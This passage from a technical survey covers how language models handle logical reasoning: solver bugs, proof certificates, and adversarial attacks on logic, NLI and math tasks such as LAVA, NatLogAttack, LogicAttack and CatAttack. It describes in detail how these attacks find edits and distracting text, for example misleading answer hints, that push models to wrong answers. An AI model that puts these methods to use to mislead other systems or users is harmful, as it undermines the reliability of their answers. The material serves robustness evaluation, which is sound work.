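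These queries are much larger than typical logic tasks. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short loop whose Verus query runs to about 6,000 lines, whereas a RuleTaker problem has at most 25 facts and rules. Timeouts are therefore a serious problem for program verification but a minor one for the puzzles that researchers give to language models.

### Solvers have bugs too

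Even if the inference rules are sound, the program that applies them may contain mistakes. Z3 has 519,367 lines of code, by Shah and colleagues' count. The main way to look for errors in such a program is *fuzzing*, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. The hard part is knowing the right answer for each input.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, solve this by combining two formulas whose answers they already know. For example, both of these are satisfiable:

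x > 0 ∧ x > 1

y < 0 ∧ y < 1

Introduce a new variable z = x + y, so that x = z − y and y = z − x. Then join the formulas with "and", and replace some occurrences of x and y:

(x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1) ∧ (z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1)

The new formula must be satisfiable too, because any solutions to the two original formulas give a solution to it. With x = 2 and y = −1, for instance, z is 1 and all four conditions hold. A solver that returns "unsat" has a bug. To fuse two unsatisfiable formulas, the method joins them with "or" and adds the condition z = x + y. Without that condition, a free choice of z could make the result satisfiable. Much like an attack on a language model, the method disguises a problem while keeping track of its correct answer.

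In four months, the method found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. Of these, 29 were soundness bugs, which can produce a wrong "sat" or "unsat". OpFuzz, a later tool that swaps the operators in existing formulas, found 909 bugs, including 130 soundness bugs, according to SPLASH (2020), a programming conference. The research project's website, testsmt, lists 386 soundness bugs in Z3 and 77 in CVC4 and cvc5. Developers have fixed 256 of those in Z3 and 68 of those in CVC4 and cvc5.

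In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) had a language model read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate test formulas. They reported 45 bugs after about ten million tests. Most were crashes, and only four were soundness bugs. Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

These numbers come from targeted searches for bugs, often in complicated or recently added features, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary query gets a wrong answer. The 45 bugs that semantic fusion found were in the code for arithmetic and strings, which a task about who is tall and nice doesn't use. But the errors can be surprisingly basic. Philipp asked Z3 whether a set B could contain 0, have no members outside {0, 1, 2, 3}, and satisfy |B ∪ B| = 4. Since B ∪ B equals B, the set {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but Z3 returned "unsat".

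### Checking the proof instead of the solver

A wrong "sat" is easy to catch if the solver also gives the values it found, because anyone can substitute them into the formula. "Unsat" comes with nothing to substitute. The solver can instead write out a *proof certificate*, a list of steps that a small separate program can check. Philipp gives a certificate for the four clauses above:

| Step | New clause | Clauses to use | What the checker does |
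|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assume x is false. Clause 1 forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces x to be true and clause 3 forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. |

An empty clause can never be true, so reaching it proves "unsat". The checker only follows the listed steps, even if the solver searched for hours to find them. This keeps the checker simple enough that we can prove mathematically that it never accepts a false certificate. If a solver bug produces a faulty proof, the checker rejects it, and we are left without an answer instead of accepting a wrong one.

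Certificates can take a lot of computation to produce. On queries from the verifier Dafny, Shah and colleagues found that Z3 solved 98.0% within a minute without producing proofs, but only 66.5% when it had to produce them. Their own solver, Sundance, which always produces a proof, solved 73.7%. Z3's lead is partly due to the choice of queries, which come from projects that Z3 had already verified. They also report that program verifiers do not check solver proofs in practice.

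Checkers can have bugs as well. Philipp found errors in three of them. One, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8, because some programming languages read numbers with a leading zero as base eight. Given the premises "x₈ is true" and "x₁₀ is false", with the 10 written as 010, it read the second as "x₈ is false", which contradicts the first, and accepted a proof of "unsat".

A solver can also produce a correct certificate for the wrong problem. SMT-LIB lets a user add premises temporarily and then withdraw them, but Sundance ignored the command to withdraw. When the only contradiction was among the withdrawn premises, it returned "unsat" with a proof that was valid only if those premises were still included, and Philipp's verified checker accepted it. To prevent this, a checker has to read the original input itself and compare it with the certificate.

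### Wrong, unknown, or right about the wrong input

When a symbolic reasoner appears to fail after an edit, we need to know what kind of failure it was. A *wrong answer* contradicts what the formulas entail. If the inference rules are sound and the reasoner wrongly reports that a conclusion follows, the cause must be a bug, and checking the proof certificate can expose the error.

A solver returns *"unknown"* when it stops without settling the question. This is different from the label Unknown in an open-world dataset, which we can prove correct by describing two situations in which all the premises hold, one where the query is true and one where it is false. *Certify What You Plant* (2026), which generates logic tasks with checkable labels, supplies such countermodels for its neutral labels, and a separate program checks them without a solver. A timeout is no evidence for the label, so an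 experimenter who records timeouts as Unknown will mark the solver right on some problems and wrong on others without it having answered any of them.

A *correct answer to a corrupted input* is harder to detect because a certificate will confirm it. The misspelled "chraged" and the missing ban on Bob both lead to answers that are right for the formulas the program received. Whether such an answer is an error depends on where the change happened. If an experimenter deletes Bob's ban from the task itself, the label changes too, and opening the door is correct. If the text contains the ban but the formulas don't, for example because a language model mistranslated it, the label stays the same and the program's answer is wrong. Finding this error requires comparing the formulas with the text.

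## How are attacks on logical reasoning built?

Researchers first attacked logic tasks with tools designed for text classifiers, which sort documents by topic or tone. HotFlip, from 2018, is a *white-box* attack, which needs access to the model's internals. It uses the model's gradients, which show how each part of the input affects the error, to estimate which change of a word or character would increase the error most. TextFooler, from 2020, is a *black-box* attack, which needs only the model's outputs. It finds the words that most affect the output, replaces them with synonyms, and checks that the result is grammatical and close in meaning to the original.

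Gaskell and colleagues ran both attacks on a RuleTaker model, using a black-box version of HotFlip that tries synonyms by brute force. Their success rates fell from over 80% to 22% and 10% when the labels were recomputed. TextFooler's check on meaning could not prevent the labeling errors, because a close synonym can still fail to match a rule's condition.

The search makes the problem worse because both attacks look for edits that change the model's answer, and the easiest way to do that with an accurate model is to change the correct answer. If the model were perfect, every apparent success would be an edit that changed the correct answer.

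### LAVA's three edits

LAVA, the attack that Gaskell and colleagues built instead, makes only edits that it can also carry out on the formulas. It can negate the query, delete premises, and replace a fact with a rule that yields the same fact from other facts. Their paper illustrates these edits on the premises {a, b, a → c}. With c as the query, they work out like this:

| Edit | Premises afterwards | What follows | Query | Label |
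|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a, b, a → c | a, b, c | c | True |
| Negate the query | a, b, a → c | a, b, c | not c | False |
| Delete b | a, a → c | a, c | c | True |
| Delete a | b, a → c | b | c | False |
| Replace a with b → a | b, b → a, a → c | b, a, c | c | True |
| Replace a with b → a and delete b | b → a, a → c | nothing | c | False |
| Replace a with b → a, and b with a → b | b → a, a → b, a → c | nothing | c | False |

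Negating the query always reverses the label, because RuleTaker follows the closed-world convention. The effect of a deletion depends on the rest of the theory.

Replacing the fact a with the rule b → a preserves the conclusions only while b remains derivable, because the rule and the fact are not equivalent. Gaskell and colleagues describe this edit as label-preserving, which is true when LAVA makes one replacement and nothing else. It is not true in the last two rows, in one case because b is gone and in the other because the two new rules are circular, like the earlier pair about the lit lamp and the bright room. LAVA still gets these labels right because it runs a solver after making all the edits.

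### How LAVA learns which edits to make

LAVA trains one neural network, the *attacker*, to find edits that fool another, the *victim*. For each task it goes through these steps:

1. The attacker, a transformer, reads the query and the premises.
2. It gives every premise one probability of deletion and one of replacement, and gives the query a probability of negation. A task with 13 premises therefore gets 27 probabilities.
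3. The program draws a set of edits at random according to these probabilities, with at most three deletions and three replacements, and applies them to both the text and the formulas.
4. ProbLog, a logic-programming system, computes the new label from the edited formulas. In under 2% of cases it cannot, because negation has made the rules circular, and the attack then counts as a failure.
5. The victim reads the edited text and returns a probability for each answer.
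6. The attacker adjusts its probabilities according to how well the edits worked.

The last step uses REINFORCE, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The score of a set of edits is

s = ln p(wrong answer),

where p is the victim's probability and "wrong" refers to the new label. The attacker compares s with b, a running average of its recent scores. If s is above b, it makes those edits more likely on similar tasks, and if s is below b, less likely. Suppose b is −3. Edits that bring the victim to 50% on the wrong answer score ln 0.5 = −0.69, well above average. Edits that leave it at 1% score −4.61, so the attacker moves away from them.

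If LAVA kept the old labels, the attacker would learn to change the correct answer instead of fooling the victim. LAVA needs no gradients from the victim, so it is a black-box attack in that respect. But it needs the formulas behind every task, which limits it to datasets that supply them, like RuleTaker.

One of the successful attacks in the paper shows how the edits combine. The original task had 13 premises and the query "Dave is not big", which was False because one premise stated that Dave was big. LAVA made seven edits:

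| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Dave is not big. | Dave is big. |
| Deleted | Charlie is blue. Charlie is furry. Fiona is round. | |
| Replaced | Dave is big. | If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big. |
| Replaced | Dave is smart. | If Fiona is blue and Charlie is furry then Dave is smart. |
| Replaced | Erin is big. | If Fiona is round and Dave is big then Erin is big. |

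The only fact left is that Fiona is blue. None of the three new rules applies, so nothing implies that Dave is big. Negating the query had reversed the label, and removing the facts changed it back to False, but the victim model answered True.

### What LAVA found

The main target was RoBERTa-large, which scored 99.3% on ordinary RuleTaker tasks. LAVA fooled it with 28.6% of its attacks. An attacker that chose randomly among the same edits succeeded 10.4% of the time, about the same as TextFooler with corrected labels, so most of LAVA's success came from learning where to edit. When LAVA generated 16 candidates per task and kept the most damaging, its success rate rose to 47% or 49% (the paper gives both figures).

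Deletions and replacements work much better together than separately. The success rate fell to 10.0% without deletions and 10.9% without replacements, but only to 25.1% without the negated query. The attack on Dave suggests that this is because replacing a fact keeps its wording in the text but makes it depend on other facts, and deleting those facts removes its support. A model that reacts to the familiar wording will then answer True.

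These edits are larger than a swapped synonym. On a measure of sentence overlap between the original and edited versions, LAVA's attacks scored 68% and HotFlip's 95%. In early experiments, Gaskell and colleagues found that an attacker with no limit on its edits could easily fool the victim by changing most of the premises. But the edited tasks then looked so unlike the training data that a failure might be due to unfamiliarity rather than poor reasoning, so they added the caps. The caps only reduce this problem, because RuleTaker has few theories that combine almost no facts with several elaborate rules about named people. After further training on LAVA's examples, the same model got most of them right.

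LAVA's attacks also worked on models it had not trained against. Between 80% and 84% of the attacks that fooled one version of RoBERTa also fooled another, compared with 65% for TextFooler and 55% for HotFlip. All the attacked models had been trained on the same dataset, which may have given them the same weaknesses.

Longer proofs were easier to attack. Attacks succeeded 19.3% of the time when the original proof used one premise, 30.0% when it used two and 47.4% when it used three or more. None succeeded in the fifth of tasks where no fact or rule in the theory matched the query. In those tasks, the correct answer to a plain statement is False whatever LAVA deletes, and LAVA cannot create a rule connecting the query to the premises.

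Gaskell and colleagues looked for patterns in the successful attacks. The victim often answered True when the query appeared among the conditions of a rule, as "Dave is big" does in the new rule about Erin. It also tended to keep its answer when LAVA deleted a fact at the far end of a long proof. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the victim searches backward from the query but stops too early. The errors could also come from a model that does no search and gives little weight to premises that share no words with the query.

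The victim model also confused rules about everyone, such as "if someone is happy then they like John" and "if someone is happy then Anne likes John". LAVA cannot generate rules of this kind, so its success rate probably understates the problem.

### Edits from natural logic

LAVA depends on formulas, which most text doesn't have. Two attacks from 2023 don't need them because they apply rules of logic directly to sentences from *natural language inference* (NLI), a related task that is older and less strict than the logic task. An NLI model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The answer can depend on general knowledge. For example, "Betty lives in Berlin" entails "Betty lives in Germany", even though the premise doesn't include the fact that Berlin is in Germany.

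*Natural logic* draws conclusions by editing sentences instead of translating them into formal logic. Someone who owns a poodle owns a dog, so replacing a word with a broader one keeps an ordinary sentence true. Under "not", the replacement must be narrower, since someone who doesn't own a dog doesn't own a poodle. *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) uses these rules to build an attack. A parser marks whether each word of the hypothesis can safely be made broader or narrower, and WordNet, a database of word meanings, supplies broader terms, narrower terms and synonyms. A language model discards the least natural results. The program then tries the remaining candidates on the target model, up to 500 for each pair of sentences, until the model gives a wrong answer.

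For example, the premise "A snow goose is a water bird" entails the hypothesis "A goose is a water bird". NatLogAttack changed the hypothesis to "A goose is a chordate". All birds are chordates, so the new hypothesis still follows, but RoBERTa no longer answered "entailment". Clare, an earlier attack that uses a language model to pick replacements, changed the premise to "A snow cat is a water bird", which entails nothing about geese.

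Because such mistakes are common, Zheng and Zhu counted an attack as successful only if most of at least three crowdworkers agreed with the intended label. By this measure, NatLogAttack succeeded against RoBERTa on 36.5% of pairs from SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, just above the best rival's 35.5%. Its lead was larger on MED, a dataset about broader and narrower terms, at 55.5% against 47.3%.

Zheng and Zhu also made edits that change the correct label. "She's wearing a nice big hat" entails that she is wearing a nice hat but not that she is wearing a nice straw hat, and RoBERTa answered "entailment" to both. Edits that changed the label from entailment to neutral succeeded on 56.8% of SNLI pairs and needed 2.6 tries on average, compared with 45.0 for label-preserving edits. A model that tends to keep its answer after an edit is vulnerable to this attack, because its previous answer is now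 wrong.

Crowdworkers can confirm that a label matches ordinary judgment, but ordinary judgment doesn't always match entailment. One of the listed attacks starts with "Many aliens drank some coke" and changes the hypothesis from drinking soda to drinking alcohol. The intended label is "contradiction", although an alien could drink both. The label follows a convention, common in NLI datasets, of treating two such sentences as competing descriptions of one scene. A model that answered "neutral" would be wrong under that convention, even though its answer fits the stricter definition of entailment used for logic tasks.

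### Edits from inference rules

Natural logic cannot chain "if" statements together. Nakamura, Mashetty and colleagues (2023), in *LogicAttack*, fill that gap with rules from propositional logic. They begin with a pair that the model already gets right, such as a premise about an older man getting a haircut and the hypothesis that a man gets a haircut. Calling these p and h, they can build a new problem from *modus tollens*, the rule that p → h and ¬h together entail ¬p. Slightly reworded, it reads:

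- Premises: If an older man is having his hair cut, then some man is having his hair cut. No man is having his hair cut.
- Hypothesis: No older man is having his hair cut.

The link between the two sentences is now a stated premise, so the new problem can be solved by logic alone, without general knowledge. Nakamura and colleagues used six inference rules, some in both directions, and also tried simply negating the hypothesis, for nine kinds of attack in total. GPT-3 wrote the negated sentences. One of the researchers checked 500 of them and judged about 98% correct.

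Across seven models and two NLI datasets, the attacks succeeded about 53% of the time. GPT-4 resisted them best, with average attack success rates of 20.0% on SNLI and 41.4% on MNLI, which draws on a wider range of texts. Modus tollens attacks were the most effective against GPT-4, succeeding 50.6% of the time on SNLI and 72.3% on MNLI. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI failed on 99.7% of the modus tollens problems. Nakamura and colleagues observe that attacks with more negated sentences tended to succeed more often. However, their attacks change several features at once, whereas ROBUSTLR varies the logical words in a controlled way.

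An almost total failure like RoBERTa's may also reflect the format. SNLI consists mostly of short descriptions of scenes, so a model trained on it has hardly seen an "if" between two statements. The paper's training experiment also suggests this. After RoBERTa was trained on about 9,000 attack examples, the attacks' success rate on SNLI fell from 56.1% to 0.7%. RoBERTa may have learned the rules, but it could have done nearly as well by learning to answer "entailment" whenever it met this style of sentence, since that is the correct answer to all the attacks built from inference rules.

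Some wording is also ambiguous. The conclusion in one attack, drawn from the "if" sentence about haircuts, is that either no older man is getting a haircut or a man gets a haircut. This is valid if "or" allows both halves to be true. A reader who takes "either … or" to mean that only one half is true should reject it, because both are true when only a young man is getting a haircut.

### Letting a language model search

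The attacks described so far all choose from a list of edits that a person wrote. Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to come up with the edits. CatAttack, a method from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), does this for mathematics problems rather than logic tasks. The attacker, GPT-4o, received a problem and its solution, with instructions to add distracting text before or after the problem without changing its wording. It also had to criticize its own draft and correct any change of meaning. A second model answered the new version, and a third judged the answer. If the answer was right, GPT-4o received the result and tried again, up to 20 times.

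The intended target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought. Because that made it slow and expensive to query, Rajeev and colleagues searched with DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same company, and then tried the successful attacks on R1:

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| V3 answered the original correctly | 1,618 |
| V3 answered an edited version incorrectly | 574 |
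| R1 also answered that version incorrectly | 114 |
| The edited problem still had its original meaning | about 68 |
| R1's answer differed from a human solution | about 55 |

The last two numbers follow from the reported shares, 60% and then 80%. So about half of the apparent successes against R1 did not hold up, even though GPT-4o was instructed to preserve the meaning and check its own work. HotFlip and TextFooler had the same problem, because a search that rewards wrong answers will also find edits that change the question. Repeated attempts create another problem, because a model that samples its words at random will sometimes make a mistake on the ninth try that the ninth edit did not cause.

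Rajeev and colleagues then picked three additions that would fit any problem: a tip about saving 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They appended these to 225 other problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the second figure counts a problem as an error if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. Random errors are more likely in three runs than in one, which may explain part of the increase.

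Individually, the tip about savings multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the misleading question doubled it. The sentence about cats had no effect on R1 and multiplied the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by only 1.24. Yet Rajeev and colleagues write in their summary that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

It is easier to see how the misleading question causes errors. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found a side length of 61 in 2,346 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the question about 175 was added, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens, ran into contradictions, and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. The added question does not change the correct answer, but a reader could reasonably take it as a hint from whoever set the problem, so it tests resistance to suggestion as much as it tests calculation.

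### Rewriting the whole problem

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLMEval-Logic*, use language models to rewrite entire logic problems. Their benchmark is in Chinese, and people with training in logic wrote its original problems about everyday situations. In one of them, a composer is choosing among four sections of an orchestra:

1. The horn requires the tuba.
2. The alto horn plays exactly when the trumpet plays and the horn does not.
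3. The tuba excludes the alto horn.
4. Exactly one of the trumpet and the tuba plays.
5. The trumpet and the alto horn cannot both play.
6. At least one of the trumpet and the horn plays.

If the horn doesn't play, rule 6 requires the trumpet, rule 2 then requires the alto horn, and rule 5 forbids having both. So the horn must play, and the only other instrument that plays is the tuba. Experts wrote formulas for each problem, and Z3 confirmed that the recorded answer followed from them. The resulting set of 246 problems is called Base.

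Problems that models solve too easily go to five language-model agents. The first looks for the shortcut that makes the problem easy and plans a change, the second rewrites the problem, the third checks that the new version is well defined, the fourth solves it independently, and the fifth examines the reasoning behind the answers. If the review or the final check fails, the problem is rewritten again. The planned changes include irrelevant premises, several names for the same thing, and questions about what would happen if a rule were different. In the orchestra problem, for example, dropping rule 5 would allow a second combination, the trumpet with the alto horn. The resulting set, called Hard, has 190 problems with about five questions each.

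These rewrites create new problems with new answers, so they show what is difficult for a model but cannot show whether it is fickle in the sense defined earlier. Fourteen configurations of models from early 2026 averaged 65.1% on Base and 22.9% on Hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on Hard, 37.5%.

Much of that gap comes from the scoring, because a model gets credit for a Hard problem only if it answers every question correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 76.0% of the individual Hard questions correctly, slightly more than its 74.0% on Base. Weaker configurations did get worse on individual questions, such as Tencent's Hy3 preview with chain of thought switched off, which fell from 51.4% to 27.4%. The agents rewrote only problems that models had been getting right, so the changes probably made those problems harder for Gemini too, but the published averages cannot show by how much.

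A published benchmark can also leak into the training data of later models, which would make their scores hard to interpret. LLMEval, the project behind the benchmark, therefore keeps 50 Base problems and 36 Hard problems private.

### Access, edits and labels

| Method | What it needs from the model | What it can change | What secures the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Gradients, in its original form | Words or characters | An assumption that small changes are harmless |
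| TextFooler | Output probabilities | Words, using synonyms | A check for similar meaning |
| LAVA | Output probabilities | The query's negation, the set of premises, and facts that become rules | ProbLog, run on the edited formulas |
| NatLogAttack | Output probabilities | Words and phrases in the hypothesis | Natural logic and a vote of crowdworkers |
| LogicAttack | Answers | The form of the problem, using fixed templates | A valid inference rule, if the negations are correct |
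| CatAttack | Answers, mostly from a cheaper model | Text before or after the problem | The attacker's own check, then a human check of the successes |
| LLMEval-Logic | Answers, to find the easy problems | Anything | Z3 for Base, language-model agents for Hard |

The success rates of these methods cannot be used to rank them, because the methods were tested on models dating from 2019 to 2026 and make different numbers of attempts. LogicAttack tries each template once, CatAttack allows 20 revisions, and NatLogAttack allows up to 500 candidates. LAVA's success rate rose by about two thirds when it had 16 candidates to choose from.

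Attacks that use only a model's outputs have found many errors, so access to its internals matters less than it might seem. Designers face a harder choice between editing text freely and being certain of the correct labels. LAVA can guarantee its labels because it knows how each of its three edits changes the formulas, but this limits it to those edits. If a language model rewrites the text freely, someone has to translate the new version into formulas before a solver can label it.

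A revised version of LLMEval-Logic, titled *HyperLogic*, shows how error-prone that translation is. Two language models independently turned each problem into code, solvers computed the answers, and a human expert reviewed the results. Zhang and colleagues report that among the audited questions where both translations led to the same answer, the expert still had to correct both translations in 27.0% of cases. Another 14.3% of these questions had ambiguous wording, which no solver could have detected from the formulas.

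## Do models track changes in "not", "and", "or" and "if"?

Sanyal and colleagues built ROBUSTLR as the first systematic test of whether models keep track of "and", "or" and "not". Each test starts from a problem that the model should find easy, such as the fact p, the rule "if p then q" and the query q. To test "and", a program adds a condition t that appears nowhere else in the theory. It then varies the facts and the rule's conclusion:

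| Rule | Facts | Correct label for q | Answer if the model ignores t |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p then q | p | True | True |
| If p and t then q | p | Unknown | True |
| If p and t then q | p, t | True | True |
| If p and t then q | p, not t | Unknown | True |
| If p and t then not q | p | Unknown | False |
| If p and t then not q | p, t | False | False |
| If p and t then not q | p, not t | Unknown | False |

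The set for "or" works the same way, with "if p or t". The set for "not" has three edits, which negate the rule's condition, its conclusion or both. Problems in the dataset also contain other facts and rules, but the proof always needs the edited rule.

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and several sizes of Google's T5 transformer on 50,000 problems containing all three words. They also gave samples of the test to three computer science students.

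| | Ordinary test | "and" edits | "or" edits | "not" edits | Average on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Students | – | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The scores on edits are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize a model both for missing a label and for overusing it. Each score covers the original problem and its edited versions. A model that ignored t in the table of "and" edits would get three of the seven problems right and score 0.26.

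RoBERTa-large did better but made the same kind of mistake. On the "and" set it scored 0.89 where the correct label was True, 0.88 where it was False and only 0.28 where it was Unknown, so it often still answered True or False after the edit had broken the proof. Clark and colleagues found the same obstinacy when they deleted sentences.

### Is "not" really the hardest word?

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that negation is the hardest of the three operators. On edits that involve only one operator, RoBERTa-large scored 0.81 for "or", 0.41 for "and" and 0.26 for "not".

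However, the sets also differ in how often the correct answer is Unknown. It is Unknown for two of the three "not" edits and four of the six "and" edits, but only two of the six "or" edits, both of which also involve "not". Adding "or t" alone never changes the label, so a model can get those edits right even if it ignores the added words.

When Sanyal and colleagues retrained and retested RoBERTa-large without any Unknown problems, the order reversed, with scores of 0.90 on "not", 0.83 on "and" and 0.77 on "or". This makes it doubtful that "not" is hard in itself. But removing the Unknown problems also removed every rule of the form "if not p", and those rules may be what makes negation hard.

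*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) found a similar weakness without editing any logical words. Three small models answered every original problem correctly, even after the researchers deleted a redundant rule. When the researchers deleted a rule that the proof needed, the models got every query right on only 25% to 30% of problems. GPT-4o did not have this weakness. It scored 79% before the deletion and 82% after it.

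The same paper reports that all three small models fell to zero when the premises contradicted each other, and that GPT-4o scored 56%. These results are weaker evidence about logical reasoning because the labels use a special convention that makes every query False in such cases. Under classical entailment, every query would follow from the premises.

### Contraposition and the distributive laws

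ROBUSTLR also contains edits that should leave the answer alone. One set replaces every rule with its contrapositive, so "if p then q" becomes "if not q then not p". The other two sets merge pairs of rules by what the paper calls distributive laws:

- "If p then q" and "if p then r" become "if p then q and r".
- "If p then q" and "if r then q" become "if p or r then q".

RoBERTa-large scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the merged rules, which resemble rules it had seen in training, but only 0.79 on contraposition. Even that overstates how well it handled the contraposed versions, because the score again includes the original problem. If a model gets the original right and the rewritten version wrong, the pair still scores 0.67. RoBERTa-large got nearly all the originals right, so 0.79 means it solved only about 37% of the contraposed versions.

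The paper gives RoBERTa-large's contraposition score as 0.79 in two tables but 0.40 in a third, although the model's other scores match. The 0.40 may cover only the contraposed versions, since it is close to the 37% calculated above, or it may be a typo.

The students scored only 0.81 on contraposition, so a low score on this edit distinguishes both neural networks and people from a theorem prover, but not from each other.

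### Rewritten rules and newer models

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on more capable models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. They generated problems whose rules all had the form "if … then" and rewrote the rules with three standard equivalences, leaving the facts and the query alone. One of their examples, with the wording shortened, looks like this:

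| Rewrite | English | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | If Aurora collects discs or knows film history, she helps preserve films. | (c ∨ k) → f |
| Material implication | It is not the case that Aurora collects discs or knows film history, or she helps preserve films. | ¬(c ∨ k) ∨ f |
| De Morgan's law | If Aurora does not both fail to collect discs and fail to know film history, she helps preserve films. | ¬(¬c ∧ ¬k) → f |
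| Double negation | If it is not the case that Aurora fails to either collect discs or know film history, she helps preserve films. | ¬¬(c ∨ k) → f |

In a "mixed" version, the program chose a rewrite at random for each step of the proof. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on the original problems, and between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers changed, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues also ran the original problems more than once to see how often answers changed without any edit. The share of answers that changed was about 20 percentage points higher with the rewrites than in these repeat runs.

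They then tried listing the equivalence laws in the prompt, with advice on when to use each one. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed version rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that the models fail to recognize logical equivalence, and they built a training method, LoGIST, to address this. But the models might also have struggled because the English was ambiguous or harder to read.

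Some of the wording is ambiguous. Suppose Aurora knows film history but does not collect discs. The double-negation rule is meant to apply to her because she does one of the two things. A reader who takes "fails to either" to mean "fails to do one of them" will think the rule requires both, and answer that nothing follows about preserving films. In the material-implication rule, only a comma shows where the opening "It is not the case that" stops applying. The paper gives no human scores on these sentences, so we don't know how often people would read them as intended.

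Liu and colleagues address difficulty with two comparisons between rewritten versions. Qwen gave different answers to the mixed and material-implication versions of 19.2% of problems, although its answers changed only 2.6% of the time on repeated runs. Between the same two versions, o3's answers changed almost equally in both directions, from right to wrong on 12.5% of problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%. Liu and colleagues argue that if difficulty were the cause, most changes would be from right to wrong.

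That argument would work for comparing an easy version with a hard one, but here both versions are hard. If awkward wording made a model fail on a random 30% of problems in each of two versions, 21% of the problems (0.7 × 0.3) would change from right to wrong between them, and another 21% from wrong to right. Difficulty alone could therefore produce symmetrical changes. A model whose accuracy fell by 20 points between the originals and the mixed version must have more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

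Like Jiang and Zhai's, the repeated runs didn't include the reworded versions, where answers may be less stable, so they don't settle the question either. The prompt's failure fits either explanation, since a model can have learned De Morgan's laws and still misinterpret the sentence they apply to. The experiment shows that the models' answers depend on how a rule is worded, but not whether this is because they fail to recognize equivalent rules or because they misinterpret the English.

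### Checking the English

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 20 kinds of equivalence-preserving edits to the formulas behind problems from FOLIO, ProverQA and a third dataset, and had a language model turn the edited formulas back into English. They used an audit to try to rule out bad wording. Across 3,091 pairs, the share of changed answers ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%.

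The results for individual edits, averaged over six models, suggest that logic was only part of the problem:

| Edit | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Reorder the premises | 14.8% |
| Repeat a premise | 15.9% |
| Replace "if … then" with "not … or" | 26.5% |
| Cancel double negations or move "not" inward | 32.3% |
| Put a double negation on the conclusion | 33.4% |
| Rename a variable in a formula | 35.6% |

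The logical rewrites changed about twice as many answers as reordering or repetition did. Renaming a variable changed even more, although it only turns "for every x" into "for every y" and need not affect the English. That figure seems to come from just 22 pairs, so it is imprecise. But it suggests that, regardless of the logical edit, many answers changed because a stiff translation of a formula had replaced a natural sentence.

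For the audit, GPT-5.4 screened 360 of the changed answers and flagged 54 as doubtful. People checked those 54 and confirmed five false alarms, or 1.4% of the sample. The true rate is probably higher, because people did not check the other 306 and the screening compared the new English with the new formula, not the original English with its formula.

One of the paper's own examples shows what such a check can miss. The original problem mentions a text-summarization model trained with machine-learning algorithms, and its premises imply that the training used supervised learning. The formal version says only that *if* the model was trained with something, that thing is a machine-learning algorithm. This would be true even if the model had been trained with nothing, so the premises no longer imply that any supervised method was involved. The language model answered "Unknown" for this reason,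 and Zhou and colleagues counted its correct answer as a failure.

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 base questions, most of them very easy, gave each four reformulations, and checked the wording by hand. A typical base question states that if it is raining the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The table gives the share of base questions each model answered correctly, the share for which it answered all five versions correctly, and its robust correctness on three kinds of edit.

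| Model | Base question | All five versions | Contraposition | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini answered all five versions correctly 60.3% of the time. Independent errors at its base rate would have given about 95%, so the need to get five answers right does not by itself explain the low score. Rewording in the passive voice barely reduced accuracy, so the drop came mainly from the logical rewrites. However, not every item in the contraposition column is a true contrapositive; one asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect.

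Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini's score on contraposition rose to 94.5%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on questions with stacked negations, such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. But it fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", because it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250, all of which Gu and Chen count as errors.

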